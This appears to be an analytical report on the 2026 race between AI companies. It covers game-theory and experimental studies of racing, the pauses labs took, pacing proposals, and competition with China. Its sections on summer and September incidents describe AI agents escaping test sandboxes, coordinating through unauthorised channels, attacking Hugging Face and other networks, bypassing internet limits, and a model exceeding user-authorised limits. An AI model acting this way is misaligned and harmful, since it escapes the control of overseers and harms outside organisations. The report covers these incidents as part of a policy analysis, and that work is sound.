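In Gan's model, two racing laboratories devote 11% of their computing power to capability research and face a 53% risk. With three laboratories, the figures are 50% and 75%. With four or five, the laboratories devote as much as they can to research and the risk reaches 81%. These figures assume that each added laboratory brings its own computing power but the industry's total danger at any given speed stays the same. If each added laboratory also adds danger, individual laboratories may do less research, but the total risk still rises with each one added, up to the five he tried.

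*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, divides a fixed amount of resources among the firms. According to Gan, it finds that splitting the industry into more firms shifts resources towards speed. This is useful support because the result doesn't depend on extra firms bringing extra computing power.

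In three models built in different ways, therefore, more competitors lead to more danger. This is their firmest point of agreement, but breaking up or merging actual companies might not have the predicted effect. The firms in these models are alike, whereas most Chinese developers trail the American leaders, so a sixth Chinese company probably adds less pressure than a third American one. According to Fudenberg and Koh, the developers in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model also decide only once, so they cannot learn to cooperate.

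### A race between paid volunteers

Models assume that players work out their best choice. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, observed how people chose. They recruited 471 people through the online platform Prolific and analysed data from 338 of them, in 172 pairs. Each participant played a company racing a competitor to develop a technology.

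In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. A Safe move took a player 1.0 step forward and an Unsafe move 1.5. Unsafe also paid better in the round itself:

| Your move | Rival plays Safe | Rival plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2.0 |

The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one, so its expected length was nine rounds. The player with more steps won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. A winner who had played Unsafe could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of Unsafe moves multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

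Before collecting data, the researchers predicted that people would play Unsafe less often when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, and that people's general appetite for risk would affect their choices. The results supported neither prediction. Players chose Unsafe 56% of the time in both groups, and 64% of the time in a 10% group added later.

The payoffs help explain why the higher maximum made so little difference. Over nine rounds, two players who always choose Safe earn 59 units each. If one of them plays Unsafe just once, that player wins the whole prize by half a step and ends with 110.4 units. Even with the 90% maximum, one Unsafe move in nine carries only a 10% chance of a setback, so the player can expect about 99 units on average.

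The strongest pattern was imitation. The odds that a player chose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after a rival's Unsafe move as after a Safe one. A player with a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe after a Safe move would therefore have about a 70% chance after an Unsafe one. In the type of analysis the researchers had planned in advance, the effect was weaker and just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

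The paper's title refers to another pattern, that players who trailed chose Unsafe more often, but the evidence for it is thin. After rounds in which both players had chosen Safe, each extra step of lead lowered the odds of an Unsafe move by about a quarter. That result was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. After rounds in which a player had chosen Unsafe and the rival Safe, the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their predictions had failed, and they say the results don't establish cause and effect.

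The researchers' own explanation is that people follow simple rules, such as starting Safe and then copying the rival. They simulated a population of players in which successful rules spread. With strong selection for success, the simulation predicted Unsafe play 99% of the time at the 10% maximum, 98% at 60% and only 2% at 90%. People's behaviour was far less extreme, and the simulation came close to it only after the researchers added a lot of random variation.

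A setback in the experiment also hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas an AI disaster could ruin the rival and everyone else. Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek, the players started level, competed for one prize and saw the exact risk on their screens. Playing for only a few pounds may also have encouraged them to gamble. The finding most likely to apply to AI companies is that players imitated each other, because the companies have copied exceptions and promises from each other's safety frameworks.

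### The same race played by language models

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues had language models play the game. The team included both researchers from the human experiment. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time, compared with 17% for OpenAI's small GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5 and 54% for GPT-5.4-nano. Three Google Gemini models chose it 73% to 83% of the time.

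These figures aren't a ranking of how careful the companies are. OpenAI's two small models had very different results, and GPT-5.4-nano matched the human average but didn't play like a person. People used a wide variety of strategies, while most models kept to one or two. Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, for example, nearly always began with a round in which both players chose Safe.

The models may not have understood the game either. Pham and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-7B, a small, older model from Alibaba that was not among the seven. It recalled the rules 97% of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time. When the researchers showed it the consequences of each move, it chose Unsafe 61% of the time, up from 52%, although the rules hadn't changed. The newer models are probably better at tracking the race, but the paper doesn't report the same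 test for them.

The researchers also ran races with three to five players. GPT-5-nano played Unsafe in 33% of its moves when it was last and 20% when it was leading or tied for the lead, which is in line with the claim about trailing humans. When the prompt described the company's executive as a keen risk-taker, the order reversed, and the model played Unsafe in 50% of its moves when last and 63% when leading. If one sentence about a fictional executive can reverse the result, these races are poor evidence of how real companies behave when they fall behind.

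## When have these companies slowed down, and why?

Anthropic and OpenAI both slowed down several times in 2026. Most of the delays lasted weeks and followed a company's own tests or a security incident. None came from an agreement between rivals. Customers noticed little, because the companies usually held back training or unreleased models and kept selling existing ones.

| When | What stopped | How long | Trigger |
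|---|---|---|---|
| February–June 2026 | General release of Anthropic's Mythos | About four months | Anthropic's own view of the danger |
| June | Sale of Anthropic's Fable 5 | Three weeks | US government order |
| Spring and summer | Some of Anthropic's training environments and outside hacking tests | Several weeks | Its own checks and break-ins during tests |
| August | Part of OpenAI's training, including its largest planned run | Two weeks for most, until 28 August for the largest run | The Hugging Face breach |
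| September | OpenAI's training and testing of its most capable models | Unclear | An agent that got past internet limits |
| October | Release of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra | Cancelled | OpenAI's own tests |
| November 2026–January 2027 | Pretraining of Anthropic's next model | At least six weeks | Precaution |

### The four-month hold on Mythos

Anthropic had Mythos by February 2026 but sold no version of it to the public until June. In April, it called the model too dangerous for the public and gave Mythos Preview only to vetted organisations, though an unauthorised group gained access to it on the day of the announcement. Fable 5, a version with safeguards, came out on 9 June. In October, Dario Amodei wrote that Anthropic had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by waiting, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical account by a developer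 who uses coding agents daily.

OpenAI caught up in the meantime. GPT-5.5, released on 23 April, made a similar jump in the British government's hacking tests, and by June GPT-5.5 Pro matched Fable 5 on Epoch AI's index. Anthropic still kept Mythos off general sale for 47 days after GPT-5.5 came out.

The lost sales were probably modest. Fable 5 made up 6% of the Anthropic tokens that businesses on Ramp bought in its first month, and roughly 11% of their Anthropic spending, because it cost about twice as much as Opus. The same share of Anthropic's total revenue from February to May, which was around $10 billion, is $1.1 billion. Some of that would only have replaced Opus sales, but Mythos might have sold better than Fable 5 because its rivals in February were weaker than those Fable 5 faced in June. Anthropic says it was short of computing power throughout, so it could sell the capacity that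 Mythos would have used.

Elon Musk said in September that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Anthropic's hold on Mythos delayed access for customers and possible attackers, but it did not necessarily delay the company's research, because a company can still use a model it hasn't released.

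### The suspension of Fable 5

Days after the launch, US export controls took Fable 5 off the market until 1 July, the only case in the table in which a government stopped a model. Based on the same 11% estimate, Anthropic lost a few hundred million dollars in sales, minus whatever customers spent on Opus instead.

Few businesses seem to have left because of it. The share of firms on Ramp that paid Anthropic rose from about 41.0% in May to 42.4% in June, while OpenAI's share barely changed. Team-level data from Vercel's gateway suggest more turnover, since most of the teams using Fable 5 in July were new to it.

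### The break-ins of summer 2026

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share open models. About 1,200 agents communicated through an unauthorised channel and about 700 took part in the attack, according to METR's investigation, as summarised in Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026).

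On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards, for two weeks on models it was preparing for release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reported that the company had also shifted resources towards safety. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later said that it had paused a quarter of its production engineering projects during a security sprint, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*.

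The pause had no visible effect on the release schedule. GPT-6 Astra began rolling out on 3 September, 56 days after GPT-5.6 Sol, close to OpenAI's 2026 average of 57 days between releases. The pause may still have delayed it, or OpenAI may have finished most of the work before August. Sam Altman told staff and the public to expect some downside. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) reports that he thought it worth accepting to maintain confidence that American companies were developing AI responsibly.

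Anthropic had similar, less severe incidents. The German news site inSüdthüringen reported that test versions of Claude escaped an isolated environment during security tests, attacked weaknesses in company networks and took data. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations. It halted outside hacking evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its post of 31 August. That post also describes the month-long freeze on changes to training environments, which began during the spring security effort and may have overlapped with the pause. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 the day after it published the post.

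### OpenAI's September pause and the cancelled Astra

On 20 September, an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs bypassed limits on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run. It then said it would pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models* (2026), instead linked the pause to summer incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI promised to resume only when it was confident in its additional safeguards. It must have resumed at least some of the work before releasing GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November.

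OpenAI also cancelled a finished product, GPT-6.1 Astra. It had planned to release the model in October, but the model did not reliably stay within the limits users had authorised, Reuters reported in late September, citing The Wall Street Journal. Exame reported that it also did worse on safety tests than Astra, the model it would have replaced. Exceeding those limits is a commercial problem for an agent as well as a safety one, because customers don't want it to change files they didn't ask it to change.

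Customers who wanted a stronger Astra therefore waited between 17 and 47 days longer, depending on when in October it would have launched. OpenAI still had a new model to sell, because it released the cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol within days of the cancellation. The gap between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra was 75 days, 18 days longer than OpenAI's average for the year, but 77 days passed between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol with no known pause.

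### Anthropic's delayed training run

Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Its CEO, Amodei, said that no incident had caused the delay and that the company wanted time to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as intended (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Anthropic will wait longer if it isn't satisfied in January.

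Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, mostly from its reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference teams, and is moving more than 100 others, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). It now trains and runs its most sensitive models only on computing clusters with tightly restricted access. It has fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Smaller research projects continue and will make up for part of the lost time.

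Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race whose American leaders are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead were three months, a rival that kept going would close half of it. The loss in sales would be smaller. The revenue jump that followed Opus 5.5 in October added about $0.5 billion a month beyond the summer trend. If the next model adds as much, a six-week delay would cost about $0.75 billion. This estimate leaves out the larger danger, that a rival uses the time to take Anthropic's existing customers.

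Anthropic's shares rose about 8% to $98.85 on the morning of the announcement, having fallen below their $83 offer price the week before, according to Reuters figures cited in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026). The rise suggests that investors didn't mind the delay, but it is weak evidence because the index company MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy. Attentive investors had also known about the delay for a month, since Anthropic mentioned it in its prospectus on 26 October.

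Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see the run begin. The objection is fair, but Tech Trenches also concedes that a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk and that something in the schedule probably did change.

Amodei announced two other restrictions on the same day. Anthropic is holding back the general release of new frontier models until it is better at detecting misuse, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Fable 5.2, released three weeks before the announcement, stayed on sale. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable models. Safety and security research is exempt, and Anthropic decides what qualifies.

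### Whether rivals gained and customers left

OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of a company slowing down while a rival was gaining. Anthropic had released Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and thezvi considered it clearly the best model available until OpenAI could respond with GPT-6.2 Astra. GPT-6.1 Astra would have been the natural competitor. Anthropic's run rate then rose by $10 billion in October. OpenAI may have judged that, so soon after the Hugging Face breach, releasing a model that exceeded its instructions would do more damage than cancelling it.

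Anthropic's November delay also came at an awkward time. Google had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October and claimed first place for the last of them on an index of coding agents, according to Freedom Bunker. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. But Anthropic's business was growing strongly again by then, and it was about to raise $81.3 billion in its stock-market listing, so both companies slowed when they could absorb a delay.

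Few customers seem to have left over any of this. Between July and October, the share of firms on Ramp that paid OpenAI rose by about one percentage point, as did the share that paid Anthropic. OpenAI told investors that its enterprise revenue doubled in the quarter that included the breach and the August pause. Spending on Anthropic's tokens dipped on Ramp in September, but complaints about Fable's price and data storage explain the dip better than any safety measure does. One or two big customers could still have cancelled without it showing in Ramp's data.

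### Calls to slow down together

The companies have been more willing to slow down on their own than they said they would be. In June, Anthropic supported a pause only if "multiple well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in multiple countries" agreed to stop under the same conditions, Fortune (2026) reported. The company argued that a pause by one developer would mostly give the lead to developers that kept going, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*. OpenAI, by contrast, emphasized that the pace of AI should not be "left to any one lab, company, or special interest group" and that democratic governments should set the rules, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

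The two positions came closer in late July, when employees of the leading companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. It had 1,134 signatories at launch, including Amodei and Anthropic's co-founders Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" that deliberate pacing would need. They did not ask for a pause or say how fast development should go.

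By the next day the letter had 1,224 signatures and the endorsement of both OpenAI and Anthropic, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would be better off cooperating. The signatories acknowledged that no laboratory could slow down alone without putting itself at a disadvantage. OpenAI announced its August pause within four weeks, but the pause was short and followed an embarrassing breach, so it is only weak evidence against their view.

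### Amodei's three steps

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, turned the general call into a plan. He gave two reasons for writing in September. AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build the next generation of AI, and the Hugging Face attack had shown him how badly a group of agents could behave. He feared that a more capable group with the same faults could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage within 6 to 12 months. He proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

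1. Each company lets a team of outside evaluators work inside it with access similar to an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, on terms that don't let China overtake the United States.

Amodei uses "pacing" to mean taking enough time to make models safe and letting outsiders confirm it, while training continues. He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models then were too weak to reveal much about the dangers of later ones. He now thinks "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk. It would take about nine delays like Anthropic's six-week one to add up to a year, even if smaller projects made up none of the lost time.

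Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators without waiting for other companies. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed with the call to pace frontier AI development and promised to match Anthropic's commitment. Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis also supported the call, but President Trump rejected a slowdown, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

Six weeks later, Anthropic told investors that it would not go further alone. thezvi reads the prospectus as accepting embedded evaluators and leaving the rest of pacing to the whole industry. The prospectus also disclosed the delayed training run, which is a form of pacing. The two statements are consistent if Anthropic will accept a delay of weeks to fix a specific security problem but not a permanently slower pace. Its computing contracts give it a strong reason to avoid the latter.

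### What the companies had carried out by December

Anthropic had made the most visible progress on embedded evaluators. On 15 October it announced that six METR employees had company laptops, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report published by CNA. The METR employees can't access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may publicly question.

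METR is the only evaluator with this level of access. At the middle of Anthropic's three levels, evaluators see less but can publish without approval. At the lowest, they carry out narrow investigations and need permission to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit reviewing part of Anthropic's August risk report, has the lowest level of access.

Reuters reported that, when negotiating the terms, Anthropic and OpenAI at first wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaking trade secrets. The companies also choose their own evaluators, which limits the evaluators' independence. thezvi thinks neither company has yet given the full access it promised.

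METR began its review on 12 August, a month before Amodei's essay, and reported its first findings on 5 November. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed around 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's own use of AI. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. If the central estimates are right, removing AI from Anthropic's research would slow the pace from 2 times the old rate to about 1.2 times. The 14-day rule would slow it far less, because researchers can keep using the previous model while they wait.

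Amodei's other two steps had produced no limit on the rate of progress. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which provides for independent evaluations, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. The Associated Press reported that it also covers internal controls, outside auditors and board committees. Amodei counts the accord as support for embedded evaluators across the industry. But it is voluntary, and it was never likely to limit speed, since Trump had just refused a slowdown. The only intergovernmental measure Amodei could point to was a new hotline with China for reporting incidents.

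By the autumn, companies were proposing limits rather than adopting them. In October, Altman briefed OpenAI's staff on three pacing proposals that the industry had discussed, according to *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* in The Information, which expected agreement to be difficult. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers stay below a shared capability limit until they can monitor their models better.

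One measure he suggests is perplexity, which is based on how well a model predicts the next token in a fixed set of text. If *L* is the average prediction loss, perplexity is

exp(*L*).

On a sample of OpenAI's internal code, *L* was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. If the company used natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.7 equally likely tokens, and GPT-4 between 2.5. Pachocki expects new abilities to appear at around 0.68 to 0.70, or about two tokens. He doesn't know which abilities, and he isn't proposing that range as the ceiling. Exame notes that laboratories use different data, so their scores aren't comparable, and that later training can make a model much more capable without changing *L*. A company could therefore stay under such a ceiling and still build a far stronger agent, which is why Pachocki wants several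 measures.

On 30 November, Amodei asked Congress for a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much more capable model to improve the next one. Anthropic released a leading model every 58 days on average in 2026. If most of those models counted as much more capable, Anthropic would release each one's successor before it was allowed to use that model to improve another. Hours later, Altman and Brockman called for limits on how much smarter than people AI may become, but Tech Trenches notes that they proposed no threshold, timetable or enforcement body.

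### What competition law allows

Any company may legally slow down by itself, but an agreement between rivals to do so may break competition law. Amodei admits that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging, and will require government support". The Sherman Act, the main US competition law, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and American courts usually condemn an agreement between competitors simply to limit output without considering its benefits. If Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to release nothing before a certain date, a court could treat that as such an agreement.

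Safety may be a poor defence in an antitrust case. In 1978, the National Society of Professional Engineers argued before the US Supreme Court that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous buildings. The court rejected the argument, because the law doesn't let competitors decide that competition itself is harmful. An AI company could argue that its case is different because the products themselves are dangerous, but few would want to test this in court.

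Rivals have more freedom to set common technical standards, which courts judge case by case, and to lobby the government together. The companies have done or proposed both. Informal encouragement from officials generally gives no protection, so the accord probably wouldn't protect a private deal on speed. Congress could grant an exemption or set the limits itself, as Amodei now wants. Exchanging plans for unreleased models is also risky for competitors. It may be safer for an independent evaluator to tell them only whether a company has kept a promise.

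### Who gains from a slowdown

Critics suspect that the leading companies want a slowdown because it would protect them. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out in September that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to list its shares when it called for restraint. He agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, and concludes that the industry shouldn't police itself. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that he didn't think Anthropic's June proposal was "a genuine call to slow down" (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*).

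The suspicion makes economic sense. Suppose a leader is three months ahead of its rival. If both halve their speed, the rival needs six months instead of three to match the leader's current model, so the leader has the best product for twice as long. If only the leader halves its speed, the rival catches up completely after six months. A leader therefore benefits from a shared slowdown but loses its lead by slowing down alone, and Anthropic's public statements likewise favor a shared slowdown over a unilateral one.

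Regulation can also protect leaders from new competitors. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the video company Argil, wrote in a response to Amodei that rules designed for companies with large legal teams would let incumbents keep newcomers out, according to Freedom Bunker. Amodei's proposals would apply only to developers at or near the frontier, so they would spare small companies but not a well-funded newcomer trying to catch up.

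Tech Trenches also notes that Anthropic published its June warning three days after filing confidentially for a listing, released Opus 5.5 ten days after the September essay, and published the November essay 11 days after its shares began trading. Anthropic releases and announces so much that some of these coincidences would happen anyway. The account's better evidence is a draft bill that Anthropic took to Congress in October. Under the bill, only the Commerce Department could have asked a judge to stop a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The bill would also have overridden some state rules. Two days after Politico reported on the bill, an Anthropic policy employee said the company would change the override, and in November Amodei argued that states should be free to go further.

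The motive is hard to establish from outside, but self-interest does not easily explain why Anthropic held back Mythos, because it lost part of its lead while OpenAI kept releasing models. The delayed training run is weaker evidence of a motive beyond self-interest, since Anthropic lost little by the delay and only Anthropic knows the original schedule. Anthropic was also winning less clearly in September than Karpf suggests, because its growth had slowed sharply over the summer while OpenAI recovered.

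### Chinese companies

There is no documented case of a Chinese developer pausing training, delaying a model or cancelling a release on safety grounds. A shortage of advanced chips caused the postponements that Reuters reported at Zhipu. DeepSeek released V4-Pro 144 days after V3.2, apparently because the larger model took that long to train.

Some delays may have gone unreported. Chinese developers publish little about their safety work, and a company that failed its regulator's required security assessment would have no reason to announce it. For most of 2026, Chinese models were too weak at hacking for their developers to face the question Anthropic faced with Mythos, whether to restrict access. The exception was Zhipu's GLM-5.3, whose weights the company published in August, while Anthropic was still restricting Mythos to organisations it had vetted.

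## Does competition with China rule out a slower pace?

Competition with China probably leaves American companies room to slow down together for several months. It leaves less room for the "extra year or two" that Dario Amodei would like, unless the American lead grows or Chinese developers slow down too. Amodei wants to enlarge the lead. His critics say nobody has explained how large it would have to be, and some warn that the measures he proposes for doing so would make an agreement with Beijing harder to reach.

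### Amodei's argument

The argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier* has five steps:

1. Chinese developers won't slow down just because American ones do.
2. If American companies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese developers will overtake them.
3. A Chinese lead would be too dangerous to accept in exchange for more time to work on safety.
4. American companies can therefore slow down only by as much as they lead.
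5. A larger lead would allow a longer slowdown, so the United States should make its lead as large as possible.

To widen the US lead over China, Amodei asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, according to *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). He also asked it to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad, the same article reports. *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, in The Indian Express, adds that he wants better protection against the theft and unauthorised distillation of American models.

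Anthropic had already argued much of this case in *2028* (2026), a policy paper of 14 May that describes two futures. In the one Anthropic prefers, tighter controls have put American models 12 to 24 months ahead. In the other, Chinese models are only a few months behind and spread quickly through China's economy and army. Anthropic asks for tighter chip controls, action against distillation and government help in exporting American AI. It argues that a close race would push companies to release models without careful testing and make governments reluctant to regulate. It also expects safety talks with China to go best when the United States is far ahead.

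One argument that a Chinese lead would be dangerous is that Chinese models have weak safeguards. Anthropic cites CAISI's finding that DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests under a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for American models. The larger worry is what the Chinese government would do with the strongest models. Anthropic points to surveillance in Xinjiang and the army's use of DeepSeek's models to coordinate unmanned vehicles.

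These examples show how China uses AI, but not that a lead of a few months would give it lasting power. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks how a marginal advantage in one model becomes military domination. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, objects on historical grounds in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. Electricity changed armies over decades, mostly through communications, transport and logistics, and Ding expects AI to spread slowly too. He admits that self-improving AI could be different. He wrote in May, and METR's November estimate of Anthropic's speed-up makes that exception more important.

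### How long a slowdown each lead allows

Suppose American companies lead by *L* months and cut their speed to a share *v* of what it was, while Chinese developers keep theirs. The lead then shrinks by 1 − *v* months every month and disappears after

*L* / (1 − *v*)

months. A lead of seven months lasts for seven months if the American companies stop completely, and for 14 if they work at half speed. Either way, they end up seven months behind where they would have been.

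Chinese developers might not keep their speed, however, because they learn partly from American models. If a share *d* of their progress depends on those models and slows down with them, the total delay that American companies can afford rises to

*L* / (1 − *d*).

The table shows this for leads of four and seven months, which are within the range of most 2026 estimates, and for the nine-month lead in one forecast.

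| American lead | Delay if Chinese developers keep their speed | If a third of their progress depends on US models | If half does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 4 months | 6 months | 8 months |
| 7 months | 7 months | 10.5 months | 14 months |
| 9 months | 9 months | 13.5 months | 18 months |

Nobody has measured the real share, so the third and the half are only illustrations. Both probably overstate the delay. Chinese developers could keep learning from models already on sale for some time after American companies stopped, and they would have less left to copy as they drew level. Having less to copy also makes catching up easier than overtaking, which would require them to find the next improvements themselves.

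A one-year delay with a nine-month lead would require at least a quarter of Chinese progress to depend on American models. With a four-month lead, that share would have to be two thirds. If Chinese progress is fully independent, a delay of one to two years requires a lead of 12 to 24 months, which is the lead Anthropic hoped for in May.

If a third of Chinese progress came from distillation and American companies blocked all of it while they kept racing, their lead would grow by four months a year. Extending it from seven months to 12 would take 15 months. Amodei fears a catastrophic attack by AI agents within 6 to 12 months, so getting ahead first and slowing down later would come too late for the danger he describes. He doesn't ask companies to wait for a larger lead before slowing down, though, and Anthropic delayed its own training run without one.

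Blocking distillation would help most during a partial slowdown. At half speed, it would make a seven-month lead last 42 months instead of 21. In a complete pause, it would not extend the lead in this calculation, because there would be no new American models to copy.

These figures assume that every leading American company slows down. If OpenAI, Google and the others had all joined Anthropic's six-week delay, it would have used up about a third of even a four-month lead over China. They didn't, and a company that slows down alone loses ground first to its American rivals, which are closer than the Chinese ones. So China is not the main obstacle to delays as short as those of 2026.

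### Zilan Qian's reply

Qian, the GovAI researcher, replied to Amodei in December. On a trip to Washington, several people told her that stricter export controls and measures against distillation would make the United States more comfortable with pacing. She asked how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. She infers from American policy that the answer is "the larger, the better", and worries that people will use "get ahead first" as a permanent argument against regulating the speed of development.

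She thinks fear of China persists, although Chinese models keep trailing on benchmarks, because people add other Chinese strengths to the comparison. In her view, these have little effect on who leads at the frontier:

- **Talent:** Researchers of Chinese origin made up 35.7% of the top AI researchers in the United States in 2025, so American companies benefit greatly from Chinese talent.
- **Electricity:** China generates about twice as much as the United States, but industry uses almost two thirds of it, and chips remain the tighter limit.
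- **Data:** Chinese makes up only about 1.1% of the text on the web, and platforms such as WeChat keep outside crawlers out. Chinese and American developers therefore pretrain on much the same, mostly Western, material.
- **Adoption:** Sales, the use of open-weight models and the spread of AI through the economy are separate from the capability of the best models.

President Trump's remarks after his September summit with Xi Jinping support her main point. He put the American lead at "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. By Amodei's rule, that would allow a slowdown of a year or more. But Trump said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was ahead. If he sees a lead as a reason to keep going, a larger lead gives him no obvious reason to slow down.

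The criticism is weaker against Amodei himself, whose rule needs no threshold because any lead allows some slowdown. Anthropic has also named a lead of 12 to 24 months as a policy goal, but it has not promised to slow down once American companies reach it.

Qian's case also depends on how the American lead is measured. GLM-5.3, for example, was closer to American models at writing cyberattacks than in general ability. If hacking is the danger that worries governments most, a general index overstates how long American companies can wait. Her argument about electricity and talent is also strongest for a slowdown of months. Over several years, China could make more of its own chips and use its spare electricity to run them.

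She and Anthropic differ most on adoption. Anthropic agrees that capability matters most, but thinks China could make up for weaker models by putting them to work faster and selling them cheaply abroad. In ChinAI, Ding disputes that China is good at adoption, noting that Chinese businesses adopt cloud computing at half the American rate even though China has cloud companies as strong as Alibaba's.

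### How China has answered

Chinese officials and newspapers have mostly attacked the motives behind these proposals. *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety*, an article in the state-run Science and Technology Daily, called the May paper "inexplicably ill-timed" and accused Anthropic of using it to belittle Chinese rivals, weaken them through American government policy and win customers abroad. It also pointed to the company's hiring of geopolitical analysts at up to $295,000 a year. It traced all this to Anthropic's high prices and recommended that the company charge less. Generating 50 million tokens with Claude reportedly cost dozens of times as much as with DeepSeek's models.

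Anthropic stands to gain from weaker Chinese competition, but that doesn't make it wrong about the policy. The newspaper explicitly set aside the merits of the proposals, so its reply leaves open whether Chinese developers depend on American chips and models.

China's commerce ministry said Amodei's September essay was further proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI". Stan notes that the ministry treated one executive's blog post as White House policy. The technology commentator Xiang Ligang made a more substantial objection in the state-run Global Times, arguing that Amodei proposes to hold China back now while accepting that pacing will eventually need its cooperation. According to Alberto, the newspaper also accused Amodei of trying to exclude China from global AI governance.

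Ding shares part of Xiang's objection, writing that tighter chip controls "will undermine cooperation". Export controls haven't prevented talks so far, since Beijing agreed to a dialogue on AI risks within two weeks of the ministry's criticism, while the controls were still in force. But that dialogue doesn't limit how fast either country develops AI, so it is little evidence of whether China would accept a limit while the controls remain.

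### What Chinese companies and the state are aiming for

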